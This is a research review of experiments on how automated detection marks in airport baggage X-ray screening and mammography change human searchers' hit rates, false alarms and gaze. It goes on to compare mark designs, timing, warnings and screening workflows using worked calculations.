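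Wrong marks can affect judgement as well as search. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people who had found a cancer were more likely to call it benign when a CAD mark was in the wrong place. The same laboratory found this effect in some experiments but not in others. The effect would produce recognition errors, as reassurance would.

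Recognition errors on images with a miscue are not enough to show that the mark reassured people about the rest of the image. Perceptual set and resource depletion could also make people look at a threat without recognising it. In Shaikh's experiment, the red line increased both search errors and recognition errors, although it did not indicate whether any other line was safe.

### Cues in an augmented-reality headset

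Warden and colleagues tested automation bias with cues in a real room. Fifty-six psychology students wore a headset with a see-through display and searched among 48 small objects made of toy blocks. They first saw a picture of the target for five seconds. The headset then showed an arrow pointing to the suspected target, a small map with the target highlighted, the picture of the target again, or nothing. Half of the students had perfect cues. For the others, a look-alike replaced the target on 17% of the trials, and the arrow or map indicated the look-alike. The correct response on those trials was to select a blue block that meant "not present". Students selected objects with their gaze, but the published results cover only speed and accuracy.

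With the arrow, accuracy was 89% when the cue was correct and 13% when it was wrong. With the picture, which gave no location, accuracy was 80% when the cue was correct and 43% when it was wrong (another passage in the paper implies 57%). When the arrow pointed to the wrong object, students who accepted that object took 11 seconds on average, and those who rejected it took 41. Warden and colleagues conclude that students mostly followed the arrow blindly, and that those who overrode it had examined the object for longer.

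Students probably spent some of those 41 seconds searching the rest of the room, which they had to do to be sure that the target was absent. At the paper's estimate of 0.4 seconds per object, one pass through all 48 objects takes 19 seconds. The students with the arrow also had to compare the object with a fading memory, while those with the picture could compare it directly. Some may have inspected the look-alike carefully and still mistaken it for the target. Each student saw only two wrong arrows, so the 13% is based on 56 trials.

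The result is consistent with people stopping early once they find something, since most students ended the search at the first object that seemed good enough. It doesn't show whether people would miss a second target, because the room contained none on those trials. Screeners also rely on a general idea of a knife in long-term memory, as Warden and colleagues acknowledge, rather than having to remember one particular object for a few seconds.

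Earlier headset research by Yeh and colleagues, some of it with soldiers, is closer to the airport problem. Warden and colleagues report that cues in the headset made people detect fewer of the other threats in the scene, even though those threats had high priority. They attribute this to attentional tunnelling, the term Goh used for the effect of the green circle on bag images. The term covers capture, early stopping and reallocation.

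### Recordings that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test capture by showing screeners the same knife in the same bag with and without a miscue, and comparing how early in the order of fixations they first fixate the knife. If the frame only delays the search, screeners should fixate the knife later when there is a miscue, but about as often in the end.

Early stopping and reallocation differ in what happens after the screener has resolved the mark. The recording doesn't show when that happens, but researchers could use the end of the first long visit to the framed area as an estimate. They could then measure dwell time on the rest of the bag until the screener answers, and count returns to the frame. Little time on the rest of the bag and few returns would indicate early stopping. If screeners keep returning to the frame while total search time stays the same, reallocation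 is the better explanation. Harmless bags with a mark are especially useful here because the search ends only when the screener decides to stop, not when they find a threat.

Reassurance has to be tested on images with no mark, where there is no frame to capture the eyes or to resolve. If screeners with an APIDS made more recognition errors on these images than screeners without one, that would point to the missing frame. More search errors would instead point to the general loss of thoroughness seen in Moher's reliable group.

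The 2025 experiment would have been almost large enough for this. One group of about 33 screeners, with 16 miscued knives each and an assumed miss rate of 30%, would produce about 158 misses. The share of search errors among them would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, or somewhat more because some screeners miss more than others. The experiment could therefore detect a shift from half search errors to two thirds, but not a shift of 5 points.

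## Whether the gain on marked threats outweighs the loss on unmarked ones

Whatever causes people to miss unmarked threats, an airport also needs to know whether screeners find more threats in total with marks than without them. If *c* is the share of threats that the machine marks, and *h* is the share of each kind that people find, then:

joint hit rate = *c* × *h*(marked) + (1 − *c*) × *h*(unmarked)

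For the location experiment in Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe's 2012 letter search, the formula gives 0.75 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 0.56, or 87%, compared with 81% without marks. The marks helped overall despite the large loss on unmarked targets.

With a worse machine, the same two hit rates would produce a net loss. The break-even share is the value of *c* at which the joint hit rate equals the unaided one:

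break-even share = (0.81 − 0.56) / (0.97 − 0.56) = 61%

### When the hit rates depend on the machine

This calculation assumes that the two hit rates stay the same when *c* changes, but people adjust to the system they use. The 2024 experiment by Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew shows how wrong the assumption can be. With circles on 75% of the targets, people found 89% of the circled targets and 42% of the others. If those rates were fixed, a system that circled only 25% of the targets would give a joint hit rate of 54%. The group that used such a system found 67.5% of the targets, slightly more than the 63% found by people without circles.

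Screeners comply less with alarms when many are wrong, which Huegli (2021) calls the cry-wolf effect in *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*. Lowering the machine's threshold will raise *c*, but the additional wrong marks may lower *h*(marked), and the joint hit rate could even fall.

When the machine is very good, screeners' greater trust in it has less effect on the joint hit rate. If the machine marks 95% of the threats and screeners find 97% of those, the joint hit rate is 95% when they find 56% of the unmarked threats and 94% when they find only 30%. The remaining danger is that the unmarked 5% may not be a random selection of threats.

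### Threat types that the software does not cover

For a type of threat that the software does not search for, *c* is close to zero. Any loss on unmarked threats then applies to nearly every threat of that type, with no gain to offset it.

Suppose that 80 of 100 threats are of types the software covers, that it marks 90% of those, and that the hit rates from the letter search apply.

| | Threats | Found without marks | Found with marks |
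|---|---|---|---|
| Covered types | 80 | 65 | 74 |
| Types not covered | 20 | 16 | 11 |
| All threats | 100 | 81 | 86 |

The total number of threats detected rises by about five, but the number of missed threats of the types the automation doesn't cover more than doubles. The loss would probably be much smaller for professional screeners, since detection of knives fell by only about 8 percentage points in the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues.

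An airport might reasonably accept some loss on knives in exchange for a gain on bombs, since a bomb can destroy the aircraft. But it can only make that choice if it knows the hit rate for each type. The average hit rate across types depends on how many threats of each type the researchers put into the test, and nobody knows the right proportions for a checkpoint.

### Why false alarms count too

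People can find more threats by stopping more bags. Signal detection theory separates this from a better ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones. It assumes that each image gives a person some evidence of a threat. Dangerous bags usually give more evidence than harmless ones, but the amounts overlap. The person reports a threat when the evidence exceeds a threshold called the criterion. Lowering the criterion raises both the hit rate and the person's own false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless bags they stop.

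Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average evidence from harmless bags and from bags with a threat, in standard deviations. Researchers calculate the criterion from the same two rates as d′:

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Suppose a screener finds 81% of the threats and stops 5% of the harmless bags without marks, but finds 87% and stops 8.1% with them. Sensitivity is 2.5 in both cases. Only the criterion, which is positive when a screener is reluctant to report a threat, has changed, from about 0.4 to 0.1. The airport could have had the same result without buying software by asking the screener to stop more bags. Either way, there would be about 310 extra secondary searches per 10,000 harmless bags. In the 2021 experiment by Rieger and colleagues, the aid had a slightly negative overall effect because false alarms rose and the hit rate did not.

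Unfortunately, d′ is not fully independent of the criterion in baggage screening. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked 31 certified screeners to judge 128 bag images without marks, either as they normally would or with a greater readiness to report a threat. When the screeners became readier, d′ fell, although their ability had presumably not changed. A likely reason is that some threats are much harder to recognise than others, so the evidence varies more among bags with a threat than among harmless ones. An alternative measure allows for this:

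d<sub>a</sub> = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [z(hit rate) − *s* × z(false alarm rate)]

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the evidence for harmless bags divided by the standard deviation for bags with a threat. It was about 0.5 in a second experiment with 124 security officers, and Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting d<sub>a</sub>, calculated with that value, alongside d′.

How much an aid appears to help can depend on the measure used. In the 2019 experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, professional screeners with the aid stopped more of the bags that contained a threat, but also more of the harmless ones. The aid improved performance by about 3% as measured by d′ and by about 12% as measured by d<sub>a</sub> with *s* = 0.5. The groups were so small that either difference could be due to chance.

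Sterchi and colleagues also recorded gaze in the experiment with 31 screeners. Greater readiness to report a threat affected the screeners' decisions but not their search errors. If marks keep screeners from fixating some threats, asking them to stop more bags is therefore unlikely to help them find those threats.

### How well people combine their judgement with the aid's

A net gain may still be much smaller than it could be. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people's performance with seven statistical models of how two decision makers might combine their judgements. Participants decided whether an image of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, with advice from an aid that was right 93% of the time.

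The contingent criterion model gives the same formula for the joint hit rate as the one above. In this model, the person lowers their criterion after the aid reports a target and raises it after an all-clear. In the much cruder coin flip model, the person keeps any answer that matches the aid's and settles disagreements at random.

The table applies some of these models to an invented case. Working alone, the person finds 80% of the threats and stops 10% of the harmless bags. The aid is right about 93% of the threats and 93% of the harmless bags. The example assumes that half of the images contain a threat, that a miss counts as much as a false alarm, and that the person and the aid make their errors independently.

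| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Coin flip | 87% | 9% | 2.5 |
| Aid alone | 93% | 7% | 3.0 |
| Best use of the aid's yes or no | 95% | 5% | 3.3 |
| Best use of the aid's strength of evidence | 97% | 3% | 3.6 |

With the dots, people's sensitivity was closest to that of the two least efficient models. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) applied the same method to colour X-ray images of bags that might contain a knife. The aid was again 93% reliable, and it gave a text diagnosis for the whole image without marking it. In all three experiments, performance was closest to the coin flip model and fell further short of the ideal than it had with abstract images.

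Even the ideal person in this example finds only 44% of the threats that the aid misses, although they would find 80% of all threats without the aid. An all-clear from a reliable aid makes a threat unlikely, so weak evidence no longer justifies stopping the bag. A loss on unmarked threats therefore does not prove that somebody is using the aid badly. At an airport, where a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm, the ideal screener would stop more of the unmarked bags than in this example.

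People do not seem to increase their use of an aid enough as it becomes more reliable. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved performance, while one that was 60% reliable did not. But people fell far short of ideal use of the two more reliable aids and came close to it only with the 60% aid, which deserved little weight. These results come from whole-image advice or abstract tasks. A mark might be easier to use well, because the person can check the framed object directly.

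### Showing a location or recommending an answer

Liechty (2019), in *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, compared a mark with a whole-image cue. Sixty people from a university community, 30 in each of two experiments, searched bag images for a knife. The experiments did not record gaze. Half of the images contained a knife, and each image appeared for 0.25 to 3 seconds.

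One aid put a yellow circle on every image, including the harmless ones, to show where a knife was most likely to be. The circle was therefore not an alarm, unlike an airport mark. The other aid put a frame around the whole image, red for "stop" and green for "pass".

Both aids improved sensitivity when they were 90% reliable. The direct comparison showed no difference between them, although the dissertation's abstract describes a greater improvement with the circle. The data were about three times as likely if the two aids were equally good as if they were not. Liechty also fitted a curve to each person's results to estimate how well they would do with unlimited time. These estimates averaged a d′ of 3.0 with the circle, 2.6 with the frame and 2.4 without an aid. The evidence supports the conclusion that the circle is better than no aid, but not that it is better than the frame.

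Neither aid helped when it was 60% reliable. At that level, the circle surrounded 60% of the knives, close to the break-even share of 61% in the letter search. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because the tasks differed so much.

The frame did not help more than the circle when it was reliable, nor did it do more harm when it was unreliable. Liechty had expected both because the frame takes over more of the decision. But the experiment probably understated the benefit of showing the location. The knife's centre was always within about 2.8° of the middle of the image, horizontally and vertically, and the images were about 15° across, so even people without a circle had only a small area to search.

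### When targets are rare

In all but a few of these experiments, targets were far more common than threats are at a checkpoint. Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010) quotes the abstract of a study in which target prevalence in simulated baggage rose and fell over 1,000 trials. People's decision criterion and the time they took to clear an image changed with prevalence, but their sensitivity (d′) stayed the same. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that professional screeners in the United States also detect threats better when threats are more frequent.

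Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, tested marks at both high and low prevalence. Each experiment had 24 participants, none of them radiologists. They searched mammograms for masses that the researchers had inserted, but the researchers did not record their gaze. A red box surrounded 60% of the cancers, 20% had a box in the wrong place, and 20% had no box. About a quarter of the healthy images also had a box.

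The table combines the published averages in those proportions. Different people took part with and without marks.

| | Cancers missed without marks | Cancers missed with marks | False alarms without marks | False alarms with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known cancer, in 50% of images | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| One known cancer, in 2% of images | 10.2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Eight possible masses, in 50% of images | 8.5% | 8.9% | 10.8% | 32.0% |
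| Eight possible masses, in 4% of images | 20.0% | 9.9% | 13.1% | 35.9% |

(Four of the eight masses were cancers and four were benign.)

With one known cancer, the marks brought no net gain. When that cancer was rare, people missed 5.6% of the marked cancers and 20.3% of the unmarked ones, so the marks had to surround about 69% of the cancers to break even. They surrounded only 60%.

People missed more of the rare cancers when there was no box (26%) than when the box was in the wrong place (15%), even though a wrong box might distract them. Only 20 of the 3,750 images without a box (0.5%) contained a cancer, compared with 1.7% of images where the box did not surround a cancer. People also cleared healthy images without a box in 0.67 seconds on average, compared with 0.93 seconds for people who worked without marks. They seem to have searched faster when there was no box because a cancer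 was less likely.

With eight possible masses, marks halved the share of rare cancers that people missed, but false alarms nearly tripled. Performance fell from about 2.0 to 1.6 when measured by d′ and hardly changed when measured by d<sub>a</sub> with *s* = 0.5. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from people being more willing to report something. It is unclear how much the marks caused this, because when Kunar and colleagues repeated the high-prevalence condition with 24 new people who saw no low-prevalence images, the false alarm rate was only about 8% with the same kind of marks.

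### From the laboratory to the checkpoint

Marks also make threats rarer among unmarked bags. If a machine marks 80% of the bombs and 10% of the harmless bags, and one airport bag in 1,000 contains a bomb, only about one unmarked bag in 4,500 contains one. In an experiment where half of the images contain a bomb, the same machine would leave a bomb in 18% of the unmarked images. People in such an experiment therefore have much more reason to search an unmarked image carefully than a screener at work does.

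Kunar's results leave it unclear whether laboratory experiments understate the harm that marks do. When cancers were rare, the gain on marked cancers was larger, both with one known cancer (4.6 percentage points instead of 0.6) and with eight possible masses (17 instead of 6). The loss on unmarked cancers grew from about 1 point to 10 with one known cancer. With eight possible masses, it shrank from about 11 points to almost nothing, because people without marks also missed a fifth of the rare cancers. Screeners' work is more like the task with eight masses, because they search for many kinds of threat, but unlike Kunar's participants, they are trained, and they probably don't stop a third of all harmless bags.

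An experiment at realistic prevalence requires many trials. Kunar's participants each judged 5,000 images in the low-prevalence condition with marks, and only 20 contained a cancer with a misplaced box. Airports already collect hit rates at a prevalence of 2–4% through threat image projection. They could compare lanes with and without marks, provided that the software marks projected threats as often as it would mark real ones. Airports would also need to count the harmless bags that screeners stop, as well as the threats they find.

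## Changing the marks, their timing and the instructions

If an airport finds that its screeners miss more unmarked threats when marks are shown, it could keep the marks but change how they look, delay them until the screener has searched the bag, or tell screeners more about the machine's mistakes. Researchers have tried several such changes, mostly on novices and mostly with images other than bags. The table uses the four explanations of misses given earlier (capture, early stopping, reallocation and reassurance).

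| Change | Cause of misses it addresses | Who was tested, on which images | Gaze on unmarked areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message instead of a frame | Capture, early stopping, reallocation | 60 people from a university pool, chocolate bars | Yes |
| Graded marks | Reassurance | Novices, coloured dots | No |
| Four-level alarms | Reassurance | 18 students, subway bags | No |
| Marks after a first search | Capture, early stopping, reallocation | Novices, mammograms or imitations of them | Yes, in one of two experiments |
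| Marks on request | Capture, early stopping, reallocation | Novices and radiologists, mammograms | Yes, for the radiologists |
| Warnings | Early stopping, reassurance | Novices, mammograms | No |
| Facts about the machine | Early stopping, reassurance | 33 airport screeners, bags | None reported |

The only experiment in the table with professional screeners measured what they knew and thought about the machine, not how many threats they found.

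### A message instead of a frame

The most drastic change is to replace the mark with a whole-image cue, so that no frame draws the screener's eyes or gives the screener a reason to stop searching.

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) compared the two kinds of help while recording gaze. In each of two experiments, 30 people looked for a small defect in a mould of 81 chocolate bars, with five seconds per image. Before each image, a message from a simulated AI system classified the chocolate as faulty or okay. In half of each experiment, a red frame also marked the supposed defect. Two-thirds of the moulds had a defect. A tenth of the images had a miscue, meaning that the system correctly reported a defect but framed an intact bar.

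The table gives the results of the second experiment, which used only the hardest kind of defect. People judged equivalent images with the frames visible and with them hidden.

| Images with a defect | Missed, message only | Missed, message and frame | Defect fixated, message only | Defect fixated, message and frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame on the defect (70 images) | 33% | 2% | 74% | 94% |
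| Frame on an intact bar (15 images) | 29% | 54% | 75% | 54% |
| System said "okay", no frame (15 images) | 43% | 51% | 69% | 68% |

(The differences in the last row were not statistically significant.)

Miscues raised misses by 25 percentage points and lowered the share of defects that people fixated by 21 points. In the first experiment, which had easier defects, both changes were about 10 points. So most of the extra misses were probably search errors.

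The response times suggest that people with a frame stopped searching early. When the system wrongly called an intact mould faulty, they answered in 3.1 seconds, while people with only the message took 4.1. If the frame had only shifted looking time from some bars to others, the total time would not have changed. People apparently checked the framed bar, saw that it was intact and concluded that the system was wrong. But most also looked at other bars, for lengths of time that varied gradually from person to person.

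On moulds with a miscue, the total time hardly changed, even though people spent 1.6 seconds instead of 2.6 on the rest of the mould. Without a frame, many of them presumably stopped because they had found the defect. This is another reason to be careful when interpreting the unchanged response times in the airport experiments.

Removing the frames would still have increased misses overall. The published averages imply that people missed about 34% of all 100 defects with the message alone and 17% with the frames. The result could be different for knives at a checkpoint with an EDSCB, because its frames are not designed to mark knives but can mislead a screener about one.

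Chocolate is also easier to check than a bag. Any irregularity in the mould was a defect, so participants only had to glance at the frame, whereas a screener may need several seconds to identify a framed bundle of cables. Müller and colleagues point out that their participants may not have known that the system could correctly detect a defect in a mould but mark the wrong place.

A weaker frame is a possible compromise. Müller and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Krupinski and colleagues in which people searched medical images with either full circles around suspected tumours or less complete marks, such as dashed circles. With full circles, people found more of the tumours inside the marked area and fewer of those outside it. The gain and the loss seem to grow together, so a weaker frame may reduce the loss only by reducing the gain as well. Krupinski's team recorded gaze but analysed it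 only within the marked areas.

### Marks that show how suspicious an object is

A graded mark shows how far an object scored above the machine's threshold, for instance with a stronger colour, whereas an ordinary frame looks the same for every score above it. Radiologists already work with graded marks. Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes* reproduces a mammogram from the eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues, with the AI system's scores in red for high risk and yellow for intermediate risk.

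Grading helps with unmarked threats only if the machine also shows its weaker candidates. In the invented example of ten bags near the start of this report, a threat that scored 0.34 went unmarked because the threshold was 0.50. A graded display could mark that threat faintly, so the screener would no longer take the lack of a frame to mean that the bag was safe. It would also mark two harmless objects that scored 0.38 and 0.47, and the screener would have to look at those too.

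Graded marks, whose colour shows the strength of the evidence, had a small advantage over plain marks in laboratory tests with 12 to 15 novices each. The novices decided which of six patches of coloured dots was most likely to be the target. A simulated aid put either plain marks on the patches above a threshold or graded marks on all six. Overall accuracy was better with the graded marks, although the advantage was weak when only 10% of the displays contained a target. Grading only the patches above the threshold was also better than plain marks, and not significantly worse than grading all six.

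That last version still leaves a low-scoring target unmarked. The results cover only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether any kind of grading helped people find the targets that plain marks would have left out. The task also involved very little search, since all six candidates were in plain view.

Zhou put the grades into a message about the whole image, shown along with the red frames. The students saw either a yes-or-no alarm ("Danger" or "Safe") or a four-level one that added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. For the version that was right 90% of the time, Zhou planned the following numbers per 100 images. The last column is calculated from them.

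| Message | Images with a threat | Harmless images | Chance of a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes-or-no alarm** | | | |
| Danger | 27 | 7 | 79% |
| Safe | 3 | 63 | 5% |
| **Four-level alarm** | | | |
| Danger | 24 | 3 | 89% |
| Warning | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| Possible safe | 2 | 7 | 22% |
| Safe | 1 | 56 | 2% |

Students' sensitivity (d′) was 1.87 with the four-level alarm, compared with about 2.8 with the yes-or-no alarm and 2.56 for the aid on its own. The four-level alarm should have been better than the yes-or-no alarm, because two of the three threats that the aid missed were among just nine images labelled "Possible safe". A student who searched those nine with special care could have found most of the missed threats. At 70% and 80% reliability, the two alarms did not differ significantly.

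Perhaps the milder messages encouraged students to overrule an aid that was nearly always right. The result could also be chance, since there were only six students at each level of reliability. Zhou recruited 21 people and analysed 18, but explains only one of the exclusions. I would not reject graded alarms on this evidence.

A third version hid every image that the aid had judged safe, so the students checked only the alarms. They therefore could not find any threats that the aid missed, which would be nine of 30 at 70% reliability and three of 30 at 90%. Students with the most reliable aid gave this version their highest trust ratings, but the ratings differed significantly on only one of five scales. Zhou did not compare this version's detection results with those of the other alarms.

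### Marks after a first search

If the marks appear only after the screener has searched the bag and given an answer, they cannot disturb that first search. The US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to use computer-aided detection (CAD) in this order when they read mammograms.

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested the delay on 20 novices who had learned to recognise cancers in mammograms. They judged 1,000 images with red boxes visible from the start and another 1,000 with the boxes shown only after they had given a first answer, which they could then change. A tenth of the images contained a cancer. The boxes surrounded 60% of the cancers and were as accurate as those in the 2017 mammogram experiments by Kunar and colleagues. The experiment did not record gaze.

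People missed 29% of the cancers when the boxes appeared immediately and 21% when they were delayed, and false alarms did not differ significantly. The delay helped when the box was in the wrong place and made no significant difference when there was no box, but it raised misses from 6% to 11% when the box was correct. Kunar suggests that people who had already given an answer were more inclined to stick to it.

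The overall figures may overstate the benefit of delaying the boxes. The statistical test gave equal weight to correct, wrong and missing boxes, although correct boxes were three times as common as either of the others. If the 29% and 21% are equally weighted averages, people missed about 40% of the cancers without a correct box when boxes were immediate and 26% when they were delayed. Weighting the results by how often each case occurred would then give overall miss rates of about 20% and 17%.

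The delay would therefore cost 5 points on correctly marked cancers and gain about 14.5 on the rest. It would stop paying off once the machine correctly marked more than this share of the cancers:

break-even share = 14.5 / (14.5 + 5) = 74%

If the published averages instead reflect the true proportions, the break-even share is 85%. Published hit rates for explosives detection with multi-view machines are 75–90%, so a delay might not help screeners find more bombs. A delay looks more promising for knives at a checkpoint with an EDSCB, where there would be few or no correct marks to lose. Both calculations assume that people's hit rates stay the same with a better machine, which is doubtful.

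It is also unclear why people missed fewer cancers with a delayed wrong box. They spent 1.25 seconds on the first look and only 0.52 on the second, so they hardly searched again. Kunar thinks they trusted the box more than their own judgement. Since they did not have to point to the cancer, a person who had overlooked it and then accepted the wrong box still scored a hit. But if delayed boxes were more persuasive, they should also have caused more false alarms on healthy images, and there was no significant increase.

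A screener who knows that help is coming might search less carefully before it arrives. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) looked for this effect in 52 non-experts and recorded the eye movements of 48 of them (*Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*). Each person searched 100 synthetic images for clusters of tiny calcium deposits, which can be a sign of breast cancer, both with delayed marks and without marks.

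People covered significantly less of the image before the marks appeared than they did when no marks were coming. They still found unmarked targets about as well as they did without the system, and marked ones much better. A large loss on unmarked targets therefore seems unlikely in this task, though a small one is possible. The second look, after the marks appeared, may have made up for some carelessness in the first.

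Kunar doubts that the safety-net effect is a problem, because delayed boxes led to fewer misses overall. But that experiment had boxes in both conditions, so although it shows that delayed boxes can be better than immediate ones, it can't show whether the first search was as thorough as an unaided search.

Delayed marks need not slow a checkpoint much, because the screener has to look again only at marked bags. With a false alarm rate of 5%, that is about one bag in 20.

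### Marks on request

Screeners could also be allowed to choose when to see the marks. In Kunar's other experiment, people gave a first answer and could then ask for the boxes. They asked on only 34% of the images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer, so they evidently couldn't tell when they needed help.

People missed more of the cancers with boxes on request than with boxes shown from the start (32% against 26%), but they also raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). Neither method gave better sensitivity. The result is shaky because Kunar had to discard about 14% of the answers, nearly all of them given in less than a fifth of a second, too fast for anyone to have searched the image.

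Experts may make better use of the choice. According to *Sharper screening*, an article about the study by Gommers and colleagues, the radiologists tended to look at more of the breast before they switched on the AI's markers and then concentrated on the flagged areas. They seem to have searched on their own first without being told to. Kunar cites another experiment by Hupse and colleagues in which marks shown on request helped readers find masses in mammograms more than automatic marks did. Cancers were common in that experiment, and it is unknown how often the readers asked for help.

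Airport screeners might not ask for the aid often enough either, since some in the 2019 experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues never switched it on.

### Warnings about the machine's mistakes

A warning is meant to make people trust the marks less, so that they keep searching after a wrong mark and do not assume an unmarked image is safe. It does not change what is on the screen.

*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* describes three experiments, each with 40 novices who searched mammograms that showed red boxes from the start. In each experiment, half of the novices read a message about the benefits of the boxes and half read a warning. Again, 60% of the targets had a correct box.

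The mild warning said that the boxes were likely to make people miss a cancer if used incorrectly. It had no measurable effect on misses or false alarms. The strong warning said that people rely on the boxes and don't search properly, that the boxes are often wrong, and that participants should ignore them. When half of the images contained a cancer, people given this warning missed fewer cancers that had a box in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms on healthy images with a box. They did not miss significantly more of the correctly marked cancers, so they had not managed to ignore the boxes.

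When only a tenth of the images contained a cancer, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not misses. That is a poor result for airports, where threats are much rarer and the warning would be meant to prevent misses.

Even the benefit at high prevalence is uncertain. The statistical evidence for fewer misses was weak (p = .04). The comparison group had read that the boxes were accurate and should be used, and no group worked without a message, so part of the difference may come from that encouragement rather than the warning. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports average response times in this experiment of 1.6 seconds with the warning and 1.7 without it, so if the warning made people search more thoroughly, they did so without taking longer.

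An airport could hardly use the strong warning, because screeners who resolve alarms on the screen have to look at the marks. The instructions in the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues were closer to the mild version, and they did not prevent the loss on knives. The experiment had no unwarned group, so we cannot tell whether the instructions reduced the loss.

Neither warning included instructions on what people should do after rejecting a box. Telling screeners to search the rest of the bag after every rejection would address early stopping more directly, and gaze recordings would easily show whether they did so.

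### Teaching screeners about the machine

Factual teaching is meant to show screeners what the machine can and cannot detect. For example, the absence of a frame should not reassure a screener about knives if the screener understands that an EDSCB does not search for them.

In *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025) randomly assigned 33 airport screeners to receive basic or detailed information about an APIDS. The screeners then took a knowledge test, filled in a trust questionnaire, and explained X-ray images on which the system had made correct and incorrect suggestions. The researchers used these explanations to judge the screeners' mental models, meaning their understanding of how the system works and why it makes mistakes.

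Screeners with the detailed information knew more facts, but their mental models were no better and they did not report more trust. With about 16 people in each group, the study could have detected only a fairly large improvement. In the group with detailed information, trust was higher among screeners who like dealing with technology, so the same information may raise trust in some people and lower it in others. More trust would not necessarily be an improvement if it led screeners to search less.

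Staufer and colleagues suggest that screeners discuss examples of the system's decisions and practise with it. This seems sensible, because people in the experiment by Moher and colleagues adjusted their search to how reliable the circles had been. But practice would have to include many more miscues than screeners meet at work, or screeners would only learn to clear the bag once they have rejected the frame.

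## Dividing the decision between screener and machine

If an airport changes the marks, their timing or the instructions, the screener still decides whether an alarm is correct. The airport can instead take that decision away from the screener, or use the machine to select which images the screener sees. These choices affect who has the last chance to catch an unmarked threat.

### Three workflows

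Under on-screen alarm resolution, the screener sees every image and can dismiss any alarm. If the machine leaves a threat unmarked, only the screener can catch it. Miscues do the most harm in this workflow, because a screener who dismisses the mark on a harmless item and overlooks an unmarked knife beside it clears the bag, and nobody looks at it again.

Under an automated decision, every bag with an alarm goes to secondary search, whatever the screener thinks of the frame. The screener still inspects the images and can stop other bags. CASRA reported in 2021 that airports in most countries use EDSCB this way. The screener still has to catch unmarked threats, but a miscue may help by sending a bag with a knife to a colleague who may open it. The knife still gets through if that colleague only swabs the bag for explosive traces, or opens it but checks only the framed object.

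Under alarm-only screening, a bag without an alarm goes back to the passenger and no screener sees its image. Screeners judge the remaining images and send suspect bags to secondary search. They see an unmarked threat only if the machine has raised a false alarm on something else in the same bag. Such a miscue gives them their only chance to catch the threat, although the frame may distract them from it. Without one, only a random check could stop the bag. CASRA describes a simulation of a Swiss checkpoint with random selection for explosives trace detection, which would not find a knife.

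### An illustration with 100 threats

Suppose that 100 bags contain a threat, and the machine correctly marks 80 and raises no alarm on the other 20. This example uses hit rates from the location experiment in the 2012 letter search, in which people found 97% of marked targets, 56% of unmarked targets, and 81% of targets when they had no marks. Those people were novices looking for letters in noise, so the example is an illustration and not a forecast for an airport.

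With on-screen resolution, screeners find 77.6 of the marked threats (80 × 0.97) and 11.2 of the unmarked ones (20 × 0.56), or about 89 in total. With alarm-only screening, they find the same 77.6 marked threats but no unmarked ones. With an automated decision, all 80 marked threats go to secondary search and the screener finds 11.2 of the unmarked ones, for a total of about 91 if secondary search finds every marked threat.

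The next table repeats the calculation for better and worse machines.

| Threats the machine marks (of 100) | Found with no machine | Found with on-screen resolution | Found with automated decision | Found with alarm-only screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 81 | 72 | 74 | 39 |
| 60 | 81 | 81 | 82 | 58 |
| 80 | 81 | 89 | 91 | 78 |
| 90 | 81 | 93 | 96 | 87 |
| 95 | 81 | 95 | 98 | 92 |

The order of the three workflows stays the same, but their position relative to unaided screeners changes. An automated decision overtakes unaided screeners once the machine marks about 57% of the threats, compared with the 61% calculated earlier for on-screen resolution. Alarm-only screening needs 84%, because it can never find more threats than the machine marks. (Like the earlier break-even calculation, this one keeps people's hit rates fixed.)

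Alarm-only screening finds fewer threats than on-screen resolution, especially with a poor machine. The difference is 34 threats when the machine marks 40% of them and three when it marks 95%. An airport might accept missing three more threats to save staff time. But alarm-only screening would still find almost no threats of the types that the software doesn't search for, however well the software detects the others.

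In practice, secondary search will miss some threats. The other two workflows also rely on it to find the threats that screeners stop, so if it misses the same share in all three, their ranking doesn't change. But an automated decision sends many more harmless bags to secondary search, which may make staff there less thorough. In the example with 80 marked threats, a drop of less than 3% in the share they find would cancel the automated decision's advantage over on-screen resolution.

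With an automated decision, an airport could also hide the frames from the screener and show them only to the colleague who searches the bag. If the screener then found unmarked threats at the unaided rate of 81%, the total would rise from 91 to 96. An airport would have to test this, because screeners who know a machine is checking the same bags may search less carefully even when they can't see its marks.

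### What happened with professional screeners

The people in the letter search found 97% of the marked targets, so taking the decision away from them would gain very little. Airport screeners, however, dismiss correct alarms far more often.

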